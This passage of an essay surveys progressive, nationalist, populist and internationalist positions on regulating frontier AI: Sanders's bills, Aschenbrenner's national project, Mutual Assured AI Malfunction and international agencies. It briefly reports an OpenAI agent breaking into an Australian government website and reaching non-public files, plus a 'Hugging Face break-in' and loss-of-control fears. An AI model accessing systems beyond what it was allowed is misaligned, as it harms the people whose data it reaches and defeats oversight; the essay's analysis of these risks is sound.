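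Worker protections regulate employers. The Office of Sen. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, describes a 63-year-old delivery driver whose employer fired him by automated email in 2021 after an algorithm evaluated his work. When he appealed, he received more automated emails. Markey's No Robot Bosses Act would stop employers from relying mainly on automated systems for such decisions. The bill would protect workers like him, but it would not address AI models that help people build weapons.

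Unions have nevertheless found allies among people who worry about weapons. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and unions of teachers, public employees and communications workers signed a letter on federal AI law that the Economic Policy Institute published. Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaign for rules on frontier models, also signed. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA had already backed SB 1047.

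#### Stopping the data centres

Sanders wants to regulate AI laboratories by restricting their data centres. In March 2026 he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws meeting a long list of conditions. New centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or take subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and people living nearby could reject them. The laws would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share the companies' wealth with the public.

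Another condition is that the federal government approve AI products before release. This licensing requirement goes further than the MONITOR Act because it covers AI products in general, not only advanced models. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries have such laws, so the bill would probably block most of these exports.

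Under a building freeze, existing data centres could keep running, so a newcomer without any would have to rent from the companies that have them. This is the dependence that Brennan and colleagues complain about. The ban on upgrades would limit the advantage, since chips age quickly, but for some years the freeze would favour Amazon, Google and Microsoft over everyone else.

Associated Press reporters thought the bill unlikely to advance (PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026), but towns and counties have acted without Congress. More than 100 communities had already enacted moratoriums when Sanders announced the bill, according to his office (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). In the November midterms, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency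 Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026). Many of those voters may have cared more about their electricity bills than about frontier models.

#### Public machines and public shares

Publicly owned computing power would give researchers and small firms an alternative to private providers. The California law that requires safety frameworks also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. In Switzerland, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight language model, in 2025. Private companies lose little from such projects. A public cluster doesn't stop anyone from building their own systems, and it would probably trail the leaders because frontier work still takes enormous amounts of computing.

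In June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in their own stock. A summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, puts the threshold at $200 million in yearly AI sales. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days, so that the public would own a share of only the AI part.

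The stock would go into a public fund under a commission of seven, including members representing labour, AI safety and privacy. The commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought harmful. The fund would also pay out 5% of its value each year, which on $7 trillion comes to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, gives two reasons for the fund. AI companies trained their models on what everyone else had written and made, so Sanders thinks everyone should share the gains. He also wants the public to be able to slow AI down. These reasons conflict, because a pause would be expensive for a government that mails out yearly cheques from AI profits and for the voters who receive them. The commission would have to promote both public safety and the fund's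 solvency.

Sanders's office also says that the companies would bear the losses if share prices fell. That is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. The public would still own half of the companies, so the cheques would shrink.

Critics on the right object mainly to the public control the bill would create. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, points out that the bill would override company bylaws and the shareholder votes that new stock normally requires. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) describes it as an entirely new regulatory regime as well as a tax. A public stake in AI companies has wider support than the bill. Trump has proposed that the government take equity in them, according to Fortune (2026), which found no official cosponsors for Sanders's version. Quartz (2026) reports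 that Altman also wants a public wealth fund. Sanders wants the public to share both the companies' money and control over them, while a fund without voting power would share only the money.

### The European version

For the European left, these companies are also foreign. Frederike Kaltheuner and Leevi Saari of the AI Now Institute argued in a 2026 series that Europe's dependence on three American cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, is an obstacle to its hopes of independence in AI. They doubt that subsidising European AI firms, or persuading Europeans to buy from them, would be enough to end that dependence.

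Cecilia Rikap, Cédric Durand and colleagues set out a more radical plan in *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* (2024). They want a group of states to build public computing infrastructure, along with search engines and AI models under new public institutions that give civil society a say. They aren't asking for a European Google, which they expect would behave like the American one.

The June shutdown of two American models made dependence look like a practical problem. A public cloud would have kept European hospitals and ministries running on other models, though not on models as good as the two that were shut down. It would also do nothing to make American laboratories more careful, so Europeans would still need regulation such as the AI Act, or an agreement with Washington.

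### Is talk of extinction a sales pitch?

Progressives disagree about whether AI could escape human control. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which argued that language models produce fluent text without understanding it. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, partly because people might lose control of civilisation. Gebru, Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter exaggerated what AI could do and distracted people from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data and gathering power.

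Three years later, Sanders's data centre bill quoted the same letter in its findings as grounds for a moratorium. The findings also include computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10 to 20% chance of wiping out humanity.

Sceptics plausibly argue that such talk serves the companies by making their products sound immensely powerful, which attracts investors, and by turning attention to machines that don't exist yet. According to Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci complained that she kept hearing people discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction" and hardly ever problems such as chatbot addiction. Brennan and colleagues, who list Gebru among their contributors, call AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at most tasks) a mythology that makes the industry's plans seem inevitable.

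Until recently, Sanders also talked mostly about jobs. His staff's 2025 report on AI proposed a 32-hour working week and a tax on robots. By September 2026 he had added loss of control to his charges against the companies. In *Pause AI Development NOW*, Sanders (2026) recounts the Hugging Face break-in and argues that if the companies' executives admit they can't fully control AI, it is irresponsible to let them make it more powerful.

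Both camps distrust the companies, but that distrust can lead people either to dismiss the companies' warnings of extinction or to believe them. Suppose two people assume that a chief executive will say whatever is good for business. One thinks the warnings raise the share price, so she ignores them. The other thinks they invite lawsuits and regulation, so he treats them as a reluctant admission. The two may have the same politics but disagree about whether the warnings help the business and how capable the models are.

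They even use some of the same history. Gebru and Émile Torres argued in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that the quest for AGI grew out of several related ideologies, including transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to go beyond human nature. For Gebru and Torres, this explains why rich men pursue a goal that the two consider undefined and unsafe. Sanders also blames transhumanism, in an Atlantic column that the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ summarises in *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026). He concludes that some of the men building AI are willing to see machines replace people, which makes the threat more believable to him.

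Events in 2026 made the sales-pitch theory harder to apply to every warning. Outside investigators, as well as OpenAI, reported on the Hugging Face break-in. In the autumn, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models for fear of losing control of them. Companies don't usually stop developing a product in order to advertise it. A sceptic could answer that a halt benefits a leading company if the law then makes its rivals halt too, but Anthropic announced its halt before any such law existed.

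None of this shows that extinction is likely. According to AI Now Institute's *Featured Work*, Khlaaf was still separating real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" in November. She proposed using the established field of risk assessment to tell them apart, which is a reasonable standard because new evidence can meet it.

It is hard to tell whether either camp is fitting its view of the danger to its politics. Sanders wanted to curb these companies long before he feared extinction, so, like the woman in the worked example, he loses nothing by believing the warnings. The sceptics also want tough regulation, and a threat to human survival would be the best argument for it, so their rejection of that argument is some evidence that they believe what they say about the technology.

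The disagreement matters most for the ban on superintelligence, because someone who thinks superintelligence is a marketing term will see little reason to create an agency to regulate it. According to the summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, a system would count as superintelligent if it matched or exceeded human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Read literally, the first definition might already cover models on sale, so much would depend on how a new cabinet-level agency interpreted it. A person who broke the ban could get 20 years in prison, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty".

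### Open weights divide the camp again

Progressives who mainly fear a closed monopoly see open weights as a remedy. Khan argued in 2024 that open-weight models could free startups from the whims of closed developers and cloud companies. A hospital or a city could also run such a model without sending anybody's data to OpenAI.

Other opponents of monopoly think publishing models mostly helps a different set of large companies. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Myers West argued in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that publishing a model leaves the computing power, the data and the main development tools with the companies that already control them. Meta had benefited because outsiders improved its Llama models for free, using software Meta had created. It could afford to give models away because it makes its money from advertising.

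Cloud companies gain too, since most people who download a large model have to rent machines to run it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap and capable model in 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted that use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became cheaper. According to AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025), DeepSeek's efficiency eased Microsoft's worries about the cost of data centres without weakening its control of the cloud.

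Another objection to open models is safety. After the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, Senator Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Senator Hawley, with whom he later worked on testing, wrote to the company about fraud, malware and harassment. Sanders's proposals would be even harder on open models, because his new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from AI systems, and it could not do this for copies that thousands of people had already downloaded.

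A progressive's position on open weights therefore depends on which danger she puts first. If she fears OpenAI and Anthropic most, she will probably favour open weights. If she fears Meta and the cloud companies most, she may think open release changes little. If she shares Sanders's fear of losing control, she will want to stop open release of the most capable models. Publicly owned open models would address the concern about Meta but not the one about safety.

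### Can progressives trust the state they need?

Most of these designs give more power to Washington, which progressives have their own reasons to fear. When Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined Sanders in announcing the moratorium, her first example of harm was that the immigration agency ICE had used AI companies to watch Americans. The bill would give the same federal government the power to approve AI products. Myers West warned in 2025 that AI companies and the state were fusing into a dangerous concentration of power, and a government that owned half of each company would be even closer to them.

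Sanders tries to guard against this in his wealth fund. The president would have to choose commissioners from a list that Congress supplies, and no party could have more than four of the seven seats. The Federal Trade Commission has a similar limit on party membership, but Trump dismissed both of its Democratic commissioners in 2025. A president who did the same to the fund's commissioners would control half the votes in every large AI company, which is the kind of control libertarians fear.

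Progressives reply that a weak regulator doesn't keep the state out of AI. ICE bought its surveillance tools without any licensing law, and a company that depends on government contracts has reason to please the government. Progressives also see corporate power as less accountable, since voters can at least remove a president. In his December speech, Sanders said people who dismiss his fears are asking the public to trust the decency of the multibillionaires who own the companies.

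Another reply is to place power where no president can take it over, such as in unions, juries, state legislatures and local votes on data centres. Amba Kak, who also co-wrote the AI Now report, said in an interview listed on the AI Now Institute's press page that government policy won't succeed unless people build power from below.

These checks work best against visible harms. Workers can strike over an algorithm that fires them, and a family can sue over one that injured a child. But a county that refuses a data centre may only send it to the next county, and a jury meets after the damage is done. Progressives who mainly fear present harms can still get much of what they want without trusting the president. Sanders can't, because he wants to stop laboratories from building superintelligence. That takes inspectors, prison terms and agreements with other governments, and whoever is president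 would have the power to use them.

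## The nationalist and populist-right case: national control, and distrust of Big Tech and global bodies

Some American nationalists also want the president to have power over AI, but their goal is for the United States to build superintelligence before China does. Those on the right share a party with populists, who see politics as a struggle between ordinary people and a self-serving elite. Populists want to beat China too, but they count Silicon Valley among the elite and would restrain the companies that the nationalists hope to enlist.

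### From rivalry with China to a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest nationalist argument in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. In *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicted that automated scientists would compress a century of military progress into less than ten years. He compared the effect to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors and drone swarms could find its submarines and missile launchers.

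He then argued that China could catch up. It could already make adequate chips, and it builds power stations much faster than the United States does. It could also steal research methods from poorly defended American laboratories, or copy the weights of a finished model. In *IV. The Project*, he wrote that no private company could probably keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. Keeping one out would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and physical protection for data centres, much of which only a government can provide.

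Aschenbrenner also didn't want a company's chief executive to command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He considered a treaty hopeless because either side could secretly break it and gain a decisive lead. He therefore thought safety depended on the United States being far ahead. With a two-year lead, it could spend six months checking that it controlled its systems and still be 18 months ahead. With a two-month lead, the same delay would put it four months behind.

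He predicted that Washington would act late and suddenly, as it did over Covid in March 2020. The trigger might be a frightening demonstration of what AI can do, or the discovery of Chinese spies in an AI laboratory. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. It would probably work through defence contracts and a nominally voluntary merger of the leading laboratories, and the researchers might never become government employees.

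Aschenbrenner called this a prediction, not a recommendation. But he also called the project the only sane option, which he can't establish by predicting it. Ball, too, expects the security agencies to step in, and he dreads it.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach points to an apparent contradiction. Aschenbrenner says he would almost never favour heavy government involvement in industry, yet Dubach reads him as calling for the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. The two positions can be consistent if the danger is great enough, as they could be for the man in the worked example. Aschenbrenner favours intervention here because he believes superintelligence would decide wars. Someone who expected AI to strengthen armies gradually could support only ordinary defence contracts and better security.

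The idea reached Congress in November 2024. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, defined as systems at least as good as people at every mental task. Congress would let the government sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. Companies would do the work, so the programme is closer to military procurement than to a state laboratory.

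All 12 commissioners, appointed by leaders of both parties, approved the report, though they voted on its 32 recommendations together. Critics complained that the commissioners had offered little evidence that China was racing towards AGI. The commissioners' recommendation also doesn't mention loss of control. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly so that America could use some of it to work on safety, whereas the commissioners asked only for the lead.

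### Would a national project provoke an attack?

The best-known objection comes from people who also want America to stay ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research group; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then head of the data company Scale AI. They agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could give one country power over all the others, but conclude that no rival would wait for that to happen.

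They imagine a Manhattan-style project as a compound in the desert, which satellites could easily see. Many of its top researchers would have to be Chinese citizens, because so many of the field's best researchers are. China's leaders would expect the project to end badly for them whether it worked or not. If the Americans kept control of a superintelligence, they could dictate terms to China, and if they lost control, it could threaten everyone.

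China would therefore have reason to stop the project early. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of possible attacks, from least to most severe. Spies could read the researchers' messages. Insiders could tamper with the training data, and hackers could quietly spoil a training run or shut down a data centre's cooling. The most severe attack is a missile strike. Burying the data centres would make them take three to five times as long to build and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

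They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists between the United States and China. They want to use it as a deterrent. Each government would make clear what it would attack and how, build data centres far from cities, and let the other side inspect enough to see that ordinary AI services pose no threat. The United States would also track advanced chips as it tracks enriched uranium and make more of them at home.

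A supporter of a national project can reply that pursuing superintelligence provokes China, whoever owns the laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues write that corporations are already funding several "AI Manhattan Projects". On this view, a company close to superintelligence should alarm China as much as a government would, and it would be easier to sabotage. This is a good reply, because it means their objection applies to any race for superintelligence, including one between companies. Still, a government that announces a race for AGI shows its intentions more clearly than a company that wants to sell software.

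History partly supports the objection. Hendrycks and colleagues note that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They didn't go through with it, and the Soviet Union answered the American bomb by building its own. Sabotage has been more common against much weaker targets, as when the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. China may well spy on and hack an American project, but a missile strike seems much less likely.

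Deterrence is also harder with AI than with nuclear weapons, because everyone can see a nuclear explosion, while AI improves gradually in many data centres at once. A government might attack over a false alarm or wait until it was too late. This weakens the alternative that Hendrycks and colleagues propose more than it strengthens the case for the national project.

Aschenbrenner would offer China and others a deal modelled on early nuclear diplomacy. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively if they gave up building their own. But China might not believe the promise, because the United States could break it without fear of punishment.

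#### Who would control the project

The project would also concentrate power at home. Aschenbrenner answers that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American government for centuries. By contrast, OpenAI's unusual governance collapsed at its first test in 2023, when its non-profit board dismissed Altman and he returned within days. Aschenbrenner wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's leaders.

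In his essay on China, however, Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with robotic soldiers and police would no longer have to fear coups or rebellions. The same would be true of an American president, so the technology Aschenbrenner forecasts would weaken a safeguard he relies on.

Rivalry can also make people accept a risk of accidents they would otherwise find intolerable. Suppose a nationalist thinks Chinese domination would be as bad as an AI catastrophe. If slowing down would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points but raise the risk of Chinese domination by 15 (both numbers are invented), he would keep going. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials will reason this way. They contrast this with the view of the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere.

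### What Washington has done by late 2026

Trump also made the comparison with the Manhattan Project, but he didn't adopt the plan. In his executive order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, he told the Energy Department to build a research platform from its supercomputers, federal scientific data and specialised AI models. Scientists are to use it on problems such as fusion power, new materials and semiconductors. The order doesn't mention AGI, and it gives officials no power over private laboratories.

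The programme had 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that the teams usually own what they invent, while the government gets the right to use it. A project meant to give the state control of AI would have the government own the inventions and give the teams the right to use them.

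The Genesis Mission is also small compared with the Manhattan Project, which by Hendrycks and colleagues' figure consumed 0.4% of American GDP, or roughly $120 billion today. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, about 15 federal agencies have committed a little over $5 billion, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help. Both houses of Congress rejected a White House request for a separate $1.2 billion budget for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work. Darío Gil, who runs the programme, said that a lack of money was limiting it. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, he has also denied reports that his office was taking money from other research.

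The actions of the security agencies fit Aschenbrenner's forecast better. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which also includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), its task is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America in the lead. In November the Justice Department created a related unit to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

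In September, Trump ordered agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The term now covers any AI in official American usage, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains, so the Force's name doesn't necessarily mean it is trying to build the superintelligence that Aschenbrenner meant.

No one has merged the laboratories or moved their researchers to a secret site, though Aschenbrenner's deadline hasn't passed. The laboratories still compete under the voluntary White House accord, whose signatories want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they are complying. The Hugging Face break-in was much like the frightening demonstration that Aschenbrenner predicted, but so far it has led only to task forces and audits.

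A merged project might still be vulnerable to spies. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report based on a year's investigation, China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and a national project would be hard to secure. If the report is right, merging the laboratories would bring any spies on their staffs into the project.

#### Lock the models up or give them away

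Nationalists disagree about open weights because they have different ideas of what it means to lead in AI. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration encouraged American companies to publish open models. Officials reasoned that people abroad would build on whichever capable models were free, and they wanted those models to be American. Aschenbrenner also wanted America to lead, but he would publish only models a couple of years behind the best. He thought the Chinese government would get any openly published superintelligence and could then run it on more machines and with less caution.

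The same disagreement extends to chip exports. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China if the government received a quarter of the revenue. Supporters of such sales want China to depend on American technology, while Hendrycks and colleagues would track each advanced chip to keep it from rivals and terrorists.

Chinese open models are already the global default, so keeping American models closed no longer stops the world from using open ones. This strengthens the administration's case for publishing good ordinary models, but it does little to justify publishing a model that can hack into power stations, since that would help China whether or not foreigners preferred American software.

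### What nationalists want in countries that are behind

European nationalists have little hope of winning a race to superintelligence, so they mostly want to avoid depending on other countries. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, which governments and companies would jointly fund. European laboratories could train models there, on European soil and under European law. But most of the chips would probably come from Nvidia, so Washington could still cut off the supply.

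China's government has gone further to reduce its dependence on American chips. Reuters reported in November 2025, from unnamed sources, that officials had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Centres in the early stages of construction had to remove foreign chips already installed. These data centres may get less computing for their money, but an American export ban can't stop them. Private Chinese companies also publish strong open models, which attract users abroad. A country that is behind loses little by giving its models away, so a Chinese nationalist can support open release out of the same concern for national advantage that leads Aschenbrenner to oppose it.

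### The populist right

Senator Josh Hawley was attacking technology companies well before he worried about advanced AI, and he published *The Tyranny of Big Tech* in 2021. In a speech to the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, he said that transhumanists were leading the AI industry and that their project went against the interests of working people. Sanders later made a similar charge.

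Most of his bills have Democratic co-sponsors. One, with Senator Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products, so that people they injure could sue the developers. Another, with Senator Blumenthal, would ban AI companions for minors, and a third, with Senator Mark Warner, would make companies report the jobs they cut because of AI.

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act goes furthest. It would set up a programme in the Energy Department, which also runs Genesis, to test powerful models for loss of control and use as a weapon. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data or weights on request. Those who released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

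The bill doesn't require a model to pass, so it falls short of licensing. But it would require the energy secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with options for dealing with superintelligence that could include nationalisation. So Hawley would consider government ownership as a way to stop or contain superintelligence, whereas Aschenbrenner expected the state to step in to win the race for it.

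Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, warns on his *War Room* podcast that AI will take young people's first jobs. In October 2025 he joined many scientists and some progressives in signing a public statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hawley and Bannon opposed the freeze on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in July 2025.

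The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, focuses on marriage and children. Its executive director, Michael Toscano, helped write a statement in the religious magazine *First Things* in January 2025 that called on the right to judge technology by whether it strengthens family life. On this view, a chatbot that acts as a teenager's girlfriend does harm even if it never says anything dangerous, because it competes with the relationships that lead to marriage and children.

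Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded, aimed his argument at libertarians. In *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* (Washington Examiner, 2026), he wrote that conservatives had always passed laws to protect the family, workers' wages and national security. He thinks acting too slowly on social media let a few companies become too powerful to control. He wants rules on transparency, accountability and fair access to AI, but does not propose a regulator.

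### Shared conclusions and different reasons

Populists and progressives both want lawsuits against developers, help for displaced workers and limits on the largest companies. Progressives usually defend these measures as ways to promote equality and democratic control of the economy, while populists want to protect the family, settled communities and the dignity of work. Many populists also have a religious objection to machines that imitate or replace people. Thayer also fears that a handful of companies with political biases could use AI to sway public opinion, as he thinks they did on social media, which is a reason few progressives would put first.

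The alliance therefore holds best on issues where its members don't have to agree on what a good society looks like. Hawley's liability bill, for example, would let a parent whose child has been harmed sue whether she votes for Sanders or Trump. The alliance breaks down over discrimination, because many progressives want developers to test for racial and sexual bias, while Trump signed an order in July 2025 against what he called "woke AI" in government. It also breaks down over Sanders's wealth fund, because a populist who distrusts Washington won't want a federal commission voting half the shares.

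Populists and China hawks disagree about immigration. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to admit more foreign AI scientists, since talent is one of its advantages. Bannon campaigned against visas for skilled workers in the winter of 2024–25 and fell out with Musk over them. Hawks see an engineer who moves from Shanghai to California as a gain for America and a loss for China, while Bannon sees someone competing with an American for a job.

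Populists can believe warnings about AI as easily as Sanders can, and Thayer is an example of how believing them can make people careless. He writes that Amodei sees a 25% chance that the technology destroys humanity, but Amodei gave that figure for the vaguer and broader possibility of things going very badly. Like Sanders, Thayer also treats Amodei's warnings as admissions, without considering the theory that they are a sales pitch.

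Hawley's record is better evidence that he means what he says about oversight. In September 2023, he and Blumenthal published a framework for an independent body that would license the developers of advanced models, even though Hawley opposed the president at the time, Joe Biden. If Hawley had wanted regulation only when his own side ran it, he would probably have waited.

### Limits at home and rivals abroad

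If the United States stops at a dangerous threshold and China doesn't, populists may get the Chinese domination that the hawks fear. Hawley's answer has been a bill, introduced in January 2025, to ban trade in AI technology with China in both directions, broadly enough to cover Chinese open models. But the leading Chinese laboratories already have good models and many of their own researchers, and the Chinese government is replacing American chips where it can. A ban might slow China down, but by less each year.

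An agreement binding both countries would deal with the problem more directly, but nationalists and populists distrust international bodies, which makes it hard for them to propose one. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Aschenbrenner would accept an international order only if America led it from a position of strength.

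Nationalists can accept a deal with one rival country more easily than a global body, because it would give no international official authority over Americans. Trump agreed with Xi Jinping in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI. But a limit on training runs would do little unless each side could check the other's data centres. Hawley would let Energy Department officials inspect an American lab's model weights, but he would find it much harder to defend letting Chinese inspectors into the lab.

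## The internationalist case: a global agency or a shared laboratory

Internationalists would let Chinese inspectors into an American lab, as long as American inspectors could visit Chinese ones. Some would go further and move the most advanced research into one laboratory that many countries own. Others want every country to agree not to do that research.

### Why one country isn't enough

On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and reached files that weren't public, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Australia couldn't have prevented this by licensing its own developers, because the agent came from an American company. A computer worm or an engineered virus would cross borders just as easily. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues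 (2023) add in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that national rules may not control the risks at home, since people can use AI products from abroad.

Competition makes this worse because a government that slows its own laboratories may only help its rivals overtake them. Two governments could therefore keep racing even if both would prefer to slow down. An agreement with inspections would let them slow down together. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council in September that the race is "the product of choices", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. This argument should persuade governments that fear where the race is heading, but a government that thinks the danger is small, or that it can win safely, has much less reason to sign.

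Internationalists also worry about concentrated power. Altman told the same meeting that "no one person or company or country" should be able to use the strongest models to impose its worldview on everyone else. A president or a chief executive can act alone, but an agency that needs the agreement of several rival governments cannot, and each of those governments has a reason to expose the others' abuses. This is a good argument for an agency that only inspects, but a weaker one for an agency that also builds AI, because whoever took over that agency would have the strongest AI in the world and no competitor.

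### An agency that inspects

The best-known proposal for an agency is in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post by Altman and two colleagues. They expected the world to need "something like an IAEA" for any project above a set level of capability or computing power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material into weapons. The AI agency could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model.

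Companies would adopt some of the rules voluntarily, and then individual countries would make them law. Smaller models, including open-source ones, would need no licences or audits, and each country would still decide what an AI may say. Altman and his colleagues also suggested that the leading developers coordinate, either through a joint project set up by governments or by agreeing on a yearly limit to how fast the most advanced AI improves.

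The companies would presumably keep their models under the agency plan. The post doesn't say which countries would have to join or what would happen to one that refused. The comparison with the IAEA also understates the AI agency's power. IAEA inspectors can report a country to the Security Council but can't order it to close a reactor, whereas the AI agency could limit the release of a company's product. If the agency had to rely on the Council for enforcement, the United States and China, where most of the leading laboratories are, could each veto any punishment.

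Ho and colleagues, who include Bengio and researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describe four possible bodies. A scientific commission, modelled on the UN's climate panel, would report what experts agree on. A governance organisation would set safety standards and perhaps check compliance, by methods ranging from countries' own reports to inspections of large data centres. A partnership of governments and companies would get advanced AI to countries that can't build it. A shared research project would work on making AI safer.

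They suggest that countries could enforce the standards through trade. Governments already refuse flights from places that lack certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization, and they could likewise refuse AI products from countries without a certificate. They could also reserve AI technology or computing power for members. The agency would then not need its own police. But these threats would work best against small countries. The United States has little need for foreign AI, and China has strong models of its own.

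A treaty could also let development continue under certain conditions. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review of proposed agreements, recommends such a treaty, in which developers above a computing threshold would have to pass audits and might have to pause if the risks became unacceptable.

### One laboratory, or none

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for very different plans. When Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced money for Europe's gigafactories in 2025, she compared them to CERN, although their main purpose is to help European companies compete. The research project that Ho and colleagues describe is closer to CERN itself. Governments and others would pay for computers and engineers, and leading researchers would study how to make AI reliable and publish what they learned about safety. Private developers would keep building AI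 and would lend the project their models.

Ho and colleagues doubt that developers would readily lend their models, because a visiting researcher could copy one or work out how to rebuild it. They also worry that the project would draw safety experts away from the companies that build the most advanced systems. Both problems would largely disappear if the shared laboratory were the only one building such systems.

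Ian Hogarth, an investor who later ran the British government's AI taskforce, proposed what he called the Island in the Financial Times in April 2023. Experts would try to build "God-like" AI inside a highly secure, isolated facility, and governments would ban all other attempts. Nobody could sell such a system outside the facility until its makers had shown it was safe.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, work out a similar idea in more detail. Any country could join their consortium. They suggest banning training runs outside it that use more than 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in recent American state laws. Cloud companies would block larger runs, and governments would check each other's enforcement. Members would also track advanced chips and refuse to sell them, or the machines that make them, to countries that stayed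 out.

The laboratory's researchers would start with systems no more capable than existing ones and try to make them provably safe. They would build stronger systems only if they succeeded. The consortium would own the results and share them among its members, beginning with narrow scientific uses such as medical research. Staff would face background checks and possible prison sentences for leaking secrets.

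Hausenloy and colleagues chose not to discuss whether governments would ever agree to this. They admit that several independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one laboratory, and they would accept a network of fewer than ten. They also admit that a computing limit works less well as developers learn to do more with less computing, so the consortium would have to keep lowering it. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a $100 million model would cost $1 million four years later, and a limit low enough to stop it would also affect universities and many ordinary companies.

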